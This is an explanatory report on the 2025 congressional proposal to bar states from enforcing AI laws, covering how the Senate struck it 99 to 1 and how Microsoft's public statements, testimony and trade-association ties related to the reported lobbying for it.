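# Microsoft and the 2025 proposal to bar states from enforcing AI laws

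## What the moratorium would have done and how the Senate removed it

In 2025 the United States Congress considered banning states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. The ban, known as the moratorium, was a clause in the budget bill containing President Trump's tax and spending plans, and would originally have lasted ten years. The House of Representatives passed it in May. Senators rewrote it several times in June, then removed it on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. Microsoft's role is disputed because the claim that its lobbyists urged senators to pass the ban comes from a June 2025 Financial Times report that relied on unnamed sources.

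Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws. The power comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it. Congress usually sets a national rule to replace the state rules, but the moratorium came with no such rule. Hung (2026) pointed out in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that it would have displaced state law whether or not there was a conflict with federal law. In *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) wrote that preemption on this scale was unprecedented without a substantial federal policy to replace state law. The nearest cases he could find were much narrower. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act stopped them from taxing internet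 access or singling out online commerce for tax. The moratorium would have affected state measures on privacy, public safety, elections and children's mental health.

### The House text

Section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* would have barred states and localities, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law of their own "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". The bill defined all three terms broadly. An AI model is a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs. An AI system is any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. An automated decision system is a computational process that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially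 influence or replace human decision making". Such a process can use statistical modelling or data analytics without any AI, so an ordinary credit-scoring formula would seem to qualify.

Under the moratorium, states could still have passed AI laws but could not have enforced them. Senator Maria Cantwell observed in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that few legislatures would bother to pass a law their state could not enforce. Cantwell, of Washington, was the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and became one of the moratorium's main opponents.

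The section had two exceptions. One spared any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty; House drafters added it shortly before the floor vote, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported. The other is harder to read. To qualify, a law had to pass three tests joined by the word "and":

- Its primary purpose and effect had to be to help AI along, by removing legal obstacles or by streamlining procedures such as permits and procurement.
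- It could not place substantive requirements on AI (on design, data handling or civil liability, for example) unless federal law imposed them, or a general law imposed them equally on comparable software without AI.
- Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, cost-based and the same for AI as for comparable systems.

Supporters pointed to the words about equal treatment. R Street's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide from a free-market think tank, said those words suggested that a general law against deceptive practices could still apply to AI. Weil found no support in the House text for the claim that it exempted general laws, and his reading fits the wording better. Consumer-protection statutes aren't written mainly to make AI easier to deploy, so they would fail the purpose test even if they treated AI and other software equally.

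The staff of Senator Cantwell, who opposed the moratorium, listed laws that it would have made unenforceable. These included Colorado's requirement, then due to take effect in February 2026, that developers and users of high-risk AI take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The list also included California's rule that developers disclose information about their training data, and bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado and three cities. Seventeen states gave consumers a right to opt out of automated profiling, and the staff expected that right to lapse wherever AI did the profiling. Because the moratorium exempted criminal penalties, a state could still have prosecuted someone for distributing a sexually explicit deepfake, but the victim would have lost any right to sue under a special state law. Parts of the list were tentative. The staff thought the moratorium would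 only "possibly" reach laws protecting performers from AI copies, for example.

In statements collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, backers of the moratorium argued that a patchwork of state rules would burden small firms most and slow the United States in its race with China. Some added that a pause would give Congress time to write a national framework.

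Opponents answered that the states were protecting consumers from discriminatory and deceptive uses of AI, and that Congress meant to suspend those protections without replacing them. Civil-rights and consumer groups had stated their opposition by May 19 in a letter to House leaders, the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which called the clause's scope "sweeping". The hope of a national framework was the weak point in the case for a pause, because section 43201 did not require Congress to write one and the ten years could have passed without any federal rule.

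### The Senate version and the broadband money

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. In the Senate, an ordinary bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Weil thought the moratorium would almost certainly have fallen short of that. A budget bill can pass with a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation, but it must comply with the Byrd Rule. Under that rule, each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and the change must not be "merely incidental" to some other purpose. A provision that doesn't change spending or revenue can stay in the bill if it is a necessary term or condition of one that does. The Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises on whether a text complies, and by custom the majority follows her advice.

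The House had placed the ban next to a $500 million appropriation for the Commerce Department to modernise its computer systems. Weil thought it absurd to call a nationwide ban on enforcing AI laws a necessary condition of that spending. He pointed out that in 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against a federal minimum wage rise that would have affected the budget far more. Fortune (2025) reported that even Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who argued that a country "can't have a patchwork of 50 states", was unsure the ban would get through Senate procedure.

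On June 5, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money. A state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet infrastructure. BEAD already had $42.45 billion, and the bill would add $500 million. Cruz expected the House's blanket ban to break the Byrd Rule, according to Inside Global Tech (2025), and a spending condition stood a better chance.

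It was unclear from the start which money was at stake. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) described a condition on the new $500 million, while Insurance Journal (2025) described one on the whole of the older broadband fund, which was about 85 times as large. Many states could have forgone a share of $500 million to keep their AI laws, but giving up a broadband grant that the government had already committed to them would have been far harder.

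The parliamentarian first cleared the provision over the weekend of June 21, which freed it from the 60-vote threshold, as Axios (2025) reported. She then reopened her review. A new draft that week renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" but did little to settle which funding its conditions covered. It applied to any state that received "amounts made available under this section" after enactment, as the Center for American Progress noted, and that section governs all of BEAD. On June 27 Senate Democrats announced her decision that the provision complied as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million. According to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025), this meant the text had to clearly exclude the older funding. Cruz declared the issue settled.

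The draft left unclear how much of a state's broadband money was at risk, because of a clause about taking money back. Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold explained the problem in *The AI Moratorium* (2025), a legal commentary. The condition on receiving money covered only new funds. But the draft also amended BEAD's rules on withdrawing grants so that the Commerce Department could take back "grant funds" from a state that broke the moratorium, without limiting which funds. A state might accept a small share of the new money, enforce a law that later turned out to fall under the ban, and lose its entire broadband grant. Declining the new money would not have made a state wholly safe either. If the department withdrew an older grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the state would have had to accept the moratorium to get the money back.

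Jake Neenan (2025) reported on June 30, in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, that Cruz's office said the new money was optional and that only states that took it could lose older funds. Cruz's office thus conceded that taking the new money would put a state's old grant at risk. The two sides still disagreed about whether a state could safely refuse it. Cantwell's office argued that the Commerce Secretary, who had to approve each state's broadband plan, could withhold approval until the state accepted its share of the $500 million. It is unclear whether he would have done so.

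The draft barred states from enforcing their AI laws but did not make the loss of funds the only penalty for doing so. Courts have let private parties sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act, so an AI company could probably have asked a judge to block a state's case against it. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), Bullock and Arnold argued that this also broke the Byrd Rule, because a right for outsiders to sue is hardly a term of a grant between the federal government and a state. The parliamentarian appears not to have ruled on the point.

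### The five-year compromise and the vote

Cruz also faced opposition within his own party. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected that the ban would undo state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She also wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act of 2024, which gives people rights over their own voice, including simulations of it. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz announced a compromise.

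Their text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, cut the moratorium to five years. It tied the pause only to the new $500 million, though a state that took the money and broke the terms could still lose grant funds, with no stated limit. It also fixed the exception for general laws, which no longer had to be mainly intended to promote AI. It listed laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness as examples. It omitted the House's exception for criminal penalties.

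The exemption protected a general law only if it dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Within hours, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium* that this condition would defeat the laws Blackburn wanted to save. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate almost by design. They acknowledged that a court might apply the condition only to the last item in the list, but they expected extensive litigation either way. Cantwell objected that states and parents would have to prove that a law did not burden a technology company too heavily. The text does not assign the burden of proof, so courts would also have had to decide who bore it.

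Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She said in a statement to Axios (2025) that the provision could let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy law before it overrode state laws.

Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already filed an amendment to remove the provision. Blackburn now offered the same amendment with Cantwell, and Inside Privacy lists Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, as co-sponsors. Its operative text reads "Strike section 40012." Senators had never adopted the five-year compromise, so they were voting on the ten-year version. In the early hours of July 1, during a marathon session of votes on amendments, they voted 99 to 1 to strike it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

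The 99-1 margin exaggerates how many senators disliked the idea. MeriTalk reported that Cruz, who had promoted the moratorium for weeks, also voted to strike it. Days earlier the outcome had looked close, and Axios calculated that opponents would need every Democrat and four Republicans. Opposition outside the Senate was still broad. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general against the provision. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, had also turned against it. The Senate passed the rest of the budget bill later on July 1, with Vice President Vance breaking a tie, and it became law on July 4 without the moratorium.

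## What Microsoft said about state AI laws before June 2025

Microsoft began asking Congress for federal AI rules in 2023, but it said little in public about state AI laws until May 8, 2025, when Brad Smith, its vice chair and president, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Cruz asked Smith and three other executives whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on state AI regulation or some form of federal preemption. The committee's official hearing record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows that Smith's answer began with "Yes". This was the closest Microsoft came to publicly endorsing the moratorium before the Financial Times report, although the House had not yet published the text.

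### Federal licences and a California bill

On September 12, 2023, Smith testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The two had just proposed that an independent federal body license companies developing the most capable AI models. Smith welcomed the plan and urged Congress to require licenses for advanced models and for high-risk uses of AI. Microsoft was asking for fairly heavy federal regulation, under which developers would need a regulator's permission before going ahead. Supporting this didn't imply opposing state AI laws, since a federal license for models need not displace state laws on hiring software or deepfakes.

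In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. OpenAI, Google and Meta publicly opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to press reports, Microsoft preferred a national law but did not formally oppose the bill. This sets Microsoft apart from its competitors only slightly, since a company has less need to oppose a bill that others are already opposing.

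In November 2024 Microsoft published a joint policy agenda, *AI for startups* (Nadella, Smith and colleagues, 2024), with Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had campaigned against SB 1047. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Smith and the firm's two founders signed it. They wrote that regulation should go ahead "only if its benefits outweigh its costs", and they counted bureaucratic burdens on startups among the costs. They wanted AI laws to focus on bad actors who misuse the technology and to avoid new barriers to starting or growing a business.

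The four did not mention state laws, preemption or a moratorium. Their cost-benefit test applies equally to federal and state rules. Their emphasis on misuse is relevant to some state laws, such as Colorado's, which places duties on developers and users of high-risk AI whether or not anyone intends harm. But it is equally relevant to the licences that Smith had requested a year earlier, which would also have applied to developers who had done nothing wrong.

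### The AI Action Plan submissions

In February 2025 the White House asked for public comments on its planned AI Action Plan, a strategy for keeping the American lead in AI. The comment period closed on March 15, and NITRD's federal page of submissions, *Comments Received in Response to*, contains 10,068 comments. The comment process was an obvious place for a company to ask the federal government to override state AI laws.

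Google did ask for federal policy to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", according to its submission, quoted by TechTarget. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared Google's proposal with OpenAI's. OpenAI wanted a voluntary federal framework that would override state regulation. Companies would let the government test their models in return for government contracts and warnings of security threats. Google was more open to binding federal rules, as long as they dealt with particular uses of AI and did not hold developers responsible for other people's misuse. It also wanted a federal privacy law that would override state privacy laws.

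IBM also asked for preemption, as Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported. So did TechNet, a technology trade association, which proposed a federal moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted". This proposal came closest to what the House later passed, but the House moratorium covered far more than frontier models and did not depend on national standards.

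According to Axios, Microsoft asked for investment in AI infrastructure and training, better access to data, faster federal permits for data centres and energy projects, and stronger protection against AI fraud. It also supported the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. Axios did not list preemption among the company's requests. In a later written answer to Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada, Smith said Microsoft had also used its submission to urge the federal government to build on existing cybersecurity standards and avoid "duplicative policies". This advice was for federal agencies, and he did not extend it to the states.

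The omission is some evidence that Microsoft did not ask for preemption, because Axios was looking for such requests and named preemption as a common theme of the filings. But its reporters worked from a summary of Microsoft's submission, and Meyer noted on March 17 that the company had not yet published the full version. The full text could have included a request for preemption that the summary left out. It is safer to conclude that Microsoft, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not make preemption one of its main requests.

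Meta's position on state AI laws is less clear. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* described Meta's opposition to export controls on open-source models and its request for an executive order declaring that training AI on copyrighted material is fair use, but neither concerns state AI laws.

### Smith's testimony of May 8, 2025

Cruz opened the May hearing by promising a bill that would, among other things, "prevent needless state overregulation". He cited the 1998 moratorium on internet taxes as a model and called it a ten-year measure, although Congress had set it at three years and later extended it.

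Smith's written testimony, *Winning the AI race*, asked for federal help with the electricity grid, skilled labour, research, public data and exports. It mentioned states mostly as users of AI and as partners in training workers. He discussed state regulation only when senators questioned him.

The first such exchange was about approval of AI systems before release. Cruz argued that "standards" was often a code word for regulation, and he compared SB 1047 to a "California DMV for AI model registration", referring to the state's vehicle-licensing office. He asked how much harm a European-style system of prior government approval would do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would be disastrous. Smith agreed and said the country had to be careful to avoid "preapproval requirements including at state levels", because they would slow innovation.

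This remark shows opposition to an uncommon kind of state law, one that requires the state's approval before a developer can release an AI model. SB 1047 would not have required California's approval. The main laws that Senator Cantwell listed as ones the moratorium would have suspended, such as Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, do not require state approval either. Someone could therefore oppose state pre-approval and still want all those laws enforced. Moments later, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said he knew of nobody on the committee, even on his own side, who was proposing European-style pre-approval.

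The remark is hard to reconcile with Smith's position in 2023, since a licence is a form of pre-approval. He may have changed his mind about licensing, or he may have objected mainly to states doing it. His last answer of the day gives some support to the second reading, because he said he wanted the federal government to lead on "pre-release reviews". But a review need not end in a decision to approve or refuse, and he did not explain how such reviews would work.

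Smith did want national standards. When Cantwell asked the witnesses whether the country needed NIST to set them, Smith and two others said yes, while Altman said no but added that they could help. Smith said that industry usually develops standards first and NIST then adopts them. In his later written answers he described such standards as voluntary, so his support for NIST was not a request for binding federal rules.

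Smith came closer to asking for those in an exchange with Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, about American influence abroad. He gave the example of privacy, saying that Congress had never passed a national privacy law, that Europe had passed two, and that most sizeable American companies now applied European rules at home because that was more efficient. He argued that a country could not shape international rules "if you do nothing". He suggested taking Cruz's "lightweight approach" and building support around it. He also told Young that technology sold around the world needed a set of laws or regulations that different countries could recognise.

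That argument is a reason to oppose the House moratorium, which would have left the United States with even less to show other countries. Smith could still have supported a pause to give Congress time to write a national law.

Smith also favoured two kinds of rules that states were already making. Schatz asked whether requiring labels on AI-generated images and music would help consumers, and Smith answered, "Generally, yes". He also told Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota that some uses of deepfakes should probably be unlawful. But Klobuchar was promoting a federal bill, and Schatz did not ask whether Congress or the states should require the labels.

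When Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked about differing state laws, Altman told her that complying with 50 sets of rules would be "quite bad". She then asked whether anyone disagreed, and the Senate Commerce Committee's record shows no reply from Smith or the others. Smith's silence is weak evidence of what Microsoft thought, because he was one of four panelists and Lummis moved quickly to her next question.

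### The ten-year question

Cruz's last and most direct question was whether each witness would support a ten-year "learning period" in which states would not issue comprehensive AI regulation, or some kind of federal preemption, so that AI companies everywhere faced the same rules. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but he liked having a single, light federal approach. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD favoured an aligned federal approach with thoughtful regulation, and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave agreed with them both.

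Only Smith began his answer with a yes. He connected the idea to an opinion article that Cruz had co-written the year before, spoke of "giving the country time", and recalled Cruz's argument that the same approach had worked for the internet. He added that many details still needed work, but said that letting the federal government lead, especially on product safety and pre-release reviews, would help the industry grow.

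Because Cruz had offered two options in one question, a yes could refer to either. Smith's remarks about time and his comparison to the internet fit the learning period better, since Cruz had presented the internet precedent as a ten-year moratorium, while his comments about federal leadership fit preemption. Smith most likely liked the general idea of restraining states while the federal government took the lead, but had not settled on a design. He was speaking for Microsoft at a Senate hearing, so the answer counts as a company position, but he gave it in a few sentences at the end of a three-hour session.

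Senators could submit further questions in writing until May 15, and the witnesses had until May 29 to answer. At least one of Smith's answers must date from after the House passed the moratorium on May 22, because it uses the new name that the Commerce Department gave its AI Safety Institute in early June. The Senate was considering the moratorium by then. No senator asked Smith about it in writing, not even Cantwell, who sent him 11 questions, and he did not raise it in his answers.

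Smith did discuss state privacy laws, writing in reply to Cantwell that the existing patchwork risked harming the economy. He cited an industry estimate that it could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, including $200 billion for small businesses. He called for a comprehensive federal privacy law, which Microsoft had advocated since 2005, and argued that stronger privacy protection would encourage innovation by giving consumers more confidence. Unlike the law he called for, the moratorium did not set a national rule.

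The question Smith answered on May 8 was also narrower than the clause the House passed two weeks later. Cruz asked about states "issuing" new and "comprehensive" AI regulation. The House clause also covered laws already in force and laws on a single subject, such as rent-setting software. By answering yes, Smith committed Microsoft to supporting some federal limit on new state AI regulation, and his earlier answer committed it to opposing state pre-approval of models. He did not tell the committee that states should stop enforcing their existing AI laws.

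## The June 2025 lobbying reports and Microsoft's reply

On June 18, 2025, six weeks after Smith's testimony, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that lobbyists "acting on behalf of" Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium. The only advocate it named was Chip Pickering, a former congressman from Mississippi and chief executive of INCOMPAS, a trade association for internet and network companies. AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI* repeated Pickering's description of the ban as "the right policy at the right time for American leadership" and reported that none of the four companies would comment.

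The phrase "acting on behalf of" leaves unclear who employed the lobbyists. A company can lobby through its own staff, an outside firm, or a trade association, which is funded by its members and lobbies for them as a group. The request was Microsoft's own if its staff or a firm it had hired asked senators for the moratorium. If only INCOMPAS asked, Microsoft may have agreed with the request or just not objected.

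Outlets that retold the story filled this gap in different ways. AppleInsider wrote that INCOMPAS was lobbying for its members. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* described lobbyists for the companies pressing the Senate and, separately, Pickering lobbying for INCOMPAS's members, which included all four companies. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, in the AI newsletter Obsolete, mentioned a single lobbyist working for all four. All three relied on the Financial Times for this point, so they provide no evidence beyond its unnamed sources.

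### The trade associations' campaign

The associations campaigned openly for the moratorium. On May 19, three days before the House vote, INCOMPAS (2025) published a statement in which Pickering gave the budget bill his "strongest endorsement" and singled out section 43201 for its "critical temporary moratorium on state regulations". INCOMPAS also sent a letter of support to Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

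Two weeks later he made the case at length to one of Guthrie's subcommittees. Pickering (2025), in *Summary of Charles (Chip) W. Pickering, Jr’s Written Testimony*, argued that a pause would give Congress and the administration time to agree on a federal strategy. Like Cruz, he cited the 1998 moratorium on internet taxes as a model. He described a health company trying to meet 50 sets of requirements for medical AI and a farmer unsure which data and transparency rules applied to software that predicts crop yields. Both examples involve everyday uses of AI, and he made no separate argument about frontier models.

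INCOMPAS still supported the proposal on June 30, the day Blackburn abandoned her compromise with Cruz, and endorsed Cruz's approach in its *Cruz AI Framework* (2025). Pickering cited a memorandum from the law firm Venable advising that state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name or likeness would survive. Arnold and Bullock had just argued the opposite about the same text. Pickering also said that the most restrictive rules of California, New York and Colorado must not become the national standard.

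The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, organised a broader coalition. In a June 9 letter to the Senate's leaders, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and more than 100 other business groups said they "strongly support" the ten-year moratorium. Most were state and local chambers, and the national signatories included associations of meat and oil producers. They argued that companies would design one product for the whole country to satisfy the strictest states, so even states without AI laws would get fewer AI services. They also warned that states and localities had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, a figure Pickering used as well, but Field (2025), in *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban*, reported that states had adopted just over 75 of them by June.

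The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, was less explicit. In a passage quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's list of supporters, ITI backed the $500 million programme, called for "a predictable national framework" and urged senators to prioritise "the AI provision". The quoted passage did not mention state laws, but the provision tied the money to a pause on enforcing them, so ITI was also endorsing the moratorium.

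Microsoft paid dues to all three associations. Its *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY24* lists the Chamber in the band from $500,000 to $999,999 for fiscal 2024, and INCOMPAS and ITI in the band from $100,000 to $499,000. Microsoft also publishes the part of its dues that each association spent on lobbying or political contributions, which is not tax-deductible. That part was $283,500 for the Chamber, $81,375 for ITI and $6,200 for INCOMPAS. The INCOMPAS amount was at most about 6 percent of what Microsoft paid the association that year.

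Fiscal 2024 ended a year before the Senate fight. PYMNTS still named Microsoft as an INCOMPAS member in June 2025, and Microsoft had very probably stayed in the other two associations too, because its *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY18* already lists all three. Since Microsoft belonged to them by fiscal 2018, it did not join any of them to promote the moratorium.

Microsoft restated on August 1, 2025, that belonging to an association does not imply endorsing all of its positions, but that the company will not support groups that devote "an abundance of their resources" to working against its business interests and policy agenda. Microsoft could therefore have disagreed with INCOMPAS about the moratorium and remained a member. Its dues helped fund organisations that lobbied for the moratorium, but this does not establish that Microsoft asked them to do so.

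### Accounts of Microsoft as a quiet participant

Reporters covering the campaign generally found Microsoft less active than some of its competitors. On June 11, a week before the Financial Times report, Field wrote in The Verge that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple had "stayed largely quiet" and had not answered requests for comment. This describes only the companies' public conduct. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) offered an explanation on June 25, reporting that companies had "largely deferred" to groups such as the Chamber and INCOMPAS.

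Obsolete's article, published as the Senate prepared to vote, drew on two unnamed sources. One, a political consultant advising opponents of the moratorium, called Meta and Andreessen Horowitz the most aggressive opponents of state AI safety rules, and described the lobbying by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as "pretty tame" in comparison. The consultant was working against the moratorium and so had little reason to play down Microsoft's part in it. But the remark describes only how hard Microsoft was lobbying. It doesn't establish what Microsoft was lobbying for, because the companies grouped with it had taken different positions. Anthropic's chief executive had publicly criticised the moratorium, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist had publicly supported preemption.

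Obsolete also quoted a lobbyist who called the moratorium a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz. According to the lobbyist, the large technology companies all wanted it but avoided asking for it themselves because they feared that requesting such sweeping deregulation would look greedy. This account would fit with the Financial Times report if the lobbyists in that report worked for trade associations, which can ask for things their members would rather not request under their own names.

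The lobbyist's account should be treated with caution because Obsolete did not explain how this person knew what Microsoft wanted. The lobbyist described what "all" the large companies wanted, but may have known more about some of them than others. The consultant also gave a different history, saying the moratorium began as a coordinated effort by technology companies that were already facing AI bills in several states.

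Obsolete's reading of the AI Action Plan submissions is firmer evidence because it is based on documents. It found that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, like Google and OpenAI, had asked the White House to override state AI laws. Amazon had complained about a growing patchwork of laws without explicitly asking for preemption, while Microsoft and Anthropic had not mentioned preemption. This goes further than Axios's summary of Microsoft's submission, which had only left preemption out of the company's main requests. If Microsoft supported preemption, it appears to have done so late. Microsoft also did not belong to TechNet, the association that had proposed a moratorium on state laws about frontier models.

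### Eric Horvitz and the Guardian's correction

For two days in June, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, appeared to have condemned a policy that the company's lobbyists were reportedly promoting. The Guardian's *Regulation ‘done properly’ can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist* was first published on June 22 under a different headline. In that version, Horvitz, who had also advised President Biden on technology, warned that Trump's plan to ban state AI regulation would "hold us back". The article contrasted his warning with the Financial Times report and noted that Microsoft had declined to comment.

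The newspaper had misunderstood Horvitz. He had said that scientists should talk to government agencies that might be making statements about "no regulation, this is going to hold us back". He was describing officials' worry that regulation would hold them back. In the original article, the newspaper inserted "that" in brackets before "this is going to hold us back", which turned the phrase into Horvitz's own warning about a lack of regulation.

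On June 24 the Guardian changed the headline and text and acknowledged in a note that it had summarised him incorrectly. The corrected article includes more of his remarks. He argued that guidance, regulation and controls can help a field advance, and that regulation could speed progress if "done properly". He also warned against "bumper stickers" claiming that regulation slows everything down.

The first version of the Guardian's article also quoted Horvitz as saying that bans on regulation "could be at odds with making good progress" in science and its applications. The Guardian removed those words without explaining why, so it is still unclear whether he was talking about bans at all. His remaining remarks do not mention states, Congress or the moratorium.

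The setting also makes it unlikely that Horvitz meant to comment on Microsoft's lobbying. According to the original article, he spoke on the previous Monday at a meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell also spoke. That matches an online panel on June 16 that the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) advertised in *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) introduces a video of a discussion with the same speakers and describes its subject as the development of artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. If the June 16 panel was the event, Horvitz spoke two days before the Financial Times published its report.

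The Guardian's corrected article still had a sentence about the "apparent contradiction" between Horvitz's comments and the reported lobbying. Little of that contradiction remains, because a person can believe that good regulation speeds up science and still want Congress to write it instead of the states. His comments are harder to reconcile with a ten-year moratorium that would have removed state rules without replacing them, but he was speaking as a scientist at an academic event and did not claim to state company policy.

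### The Humphries statement

The Guardian's correction also included Microsoft's reply. Fred Humphries, the company's corporate vice president for US government affairs, said the country must avoid a future in which "50 different states have enacted 50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". Microsoft therefore supported "federal preemption on frontier models and their security and safety". He added that states should still be able to act in "areas where they have traditionally exercised authority".

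Humphries stated Microsoft's position more precisely than Smith had in May. The new position resembled what Google had requested in its AI Action Plan submission. But Humphries did not endorse or reject the moratorium by name, nor did he confirm or deny that lobbyists acting for Microsoft had urged senators to pass it.

Bloomberg Government published its story the next day and quoted only Humphries's sentence about 50 conflicting approaches. It placed the quotation directly after a statement from the Chamber of Commerce, which supported the moratorium because it would stop "confusing" state and local rules. In that position, Humphries seems to be giving a second argument for the moratorium. Bloomberg left out the words that limited Microsoft's request to frontier models and kept a role for the states. Someone who read only the shorter quotation could reasonably conclude that Microsoft wanted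 Congress to block state AI laws in general.

Both versions describe the states' approaches as "conflicting", a stronger claim than saying they differ. Obsolete looked for true conflicts, where one state's AI law requires what another's forbids, and found little evidence of any. When Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for examples, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that state bills used 57 different definitions of AI. Such variation can make compliance expensive, but a company can usually handle it by following the strictest rule. Humphries was also warning about future laws. No state had yet enacted a comprehensive safety law for frontier models, as Newsom had vetoed California's SB 1047.

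### Three state laws

Comparing Microsoft's stated position with the moratorium's text shows how far apart they were. The table applies each to three kinds of state legislation.

| State legislation | Would the moratorium have blocked enforcement? | Would the preemption Humphries described? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, on the safety of frontier models | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado's AI Act, on discrimination in automated decisions | Yes | Probably not |
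| Minnesota's laws on deepfakes in elections and sexual images | Partly or fully, depending on the version and the penalty | Almost certainly not |

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the bill was awaiting the governor's decision when the Senate voted. According to Obsolete, it would require developers of powerful AI models to test them for safety and assess their risks. The moratorium covered any state law regulating AI models, and none of its exceptions would have exempted a bill aimed specifically at their developers. Humphries also wanted Congress to override this kind of law, but the effects could have differed. The moratorium would have put nothing in place of New York's requirements, while Humphries did not say whether Microsoft wanted Congress to set requirements of its own.

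MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* cited Colorado's law as an example of the comprehensive state laws that the moratorium would block. The law regulates software according to the decisions it influences, such as hiring, so even a simple system can be covered. States have long regulated discrimination and consumer protection, so the law seems to fall within the areas that Humphries wanted to leave to them. But he did not define "safety", and a company that built a frontier model into a hiring tool might argue that Colorado was regulating the model. Pickering, by contrast, had named Colorado as one of the states whose rules should not set the national standard.

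Whether the moratorium would have blocked state deepfake laws depends on the draft. Steve Elkins, a Democratic state representative, told the privacy association IAPP in *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers* that Minnesota's laws on deepfakes in elections and revenge pornography would clearly be paused. The House text's exception for criminal penalties would have spared any criminal provisions in those laws, but the Center for American Progress pointed out that Cruz's first Senate version omitted the exception.

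Cruz's revised draft of June 25 let states keep "tech-neutral" laws, and the Senate Commerce Committee said these included laws on explicit content. That would have protected a general ban on sharing intimate images without consent, but done much less for a statute written only for AI-generated images, which is not tech-neutral. The preemption Humphries described would have left both kinds of law alone. They punish what a person does with an image or recording, and states have traditionally handled both elections and most criminal law.

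The consumer group Public Citizen estimated that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, from deepfake bans to rules on self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). By contrast, preemption limited to frontier-model safety would have blocked few if any laws already in force, and would mainly have affected bills such as New York's. The Institute for Law & AI compared the moratorium's scope with that of the Airline Deregulation Act, which overrode state rules on defined subjects. An airline law as broad as the moratorium would have stopped states from regulating aeroplanes at all. Humphries was asking for something closer to the actual Act.

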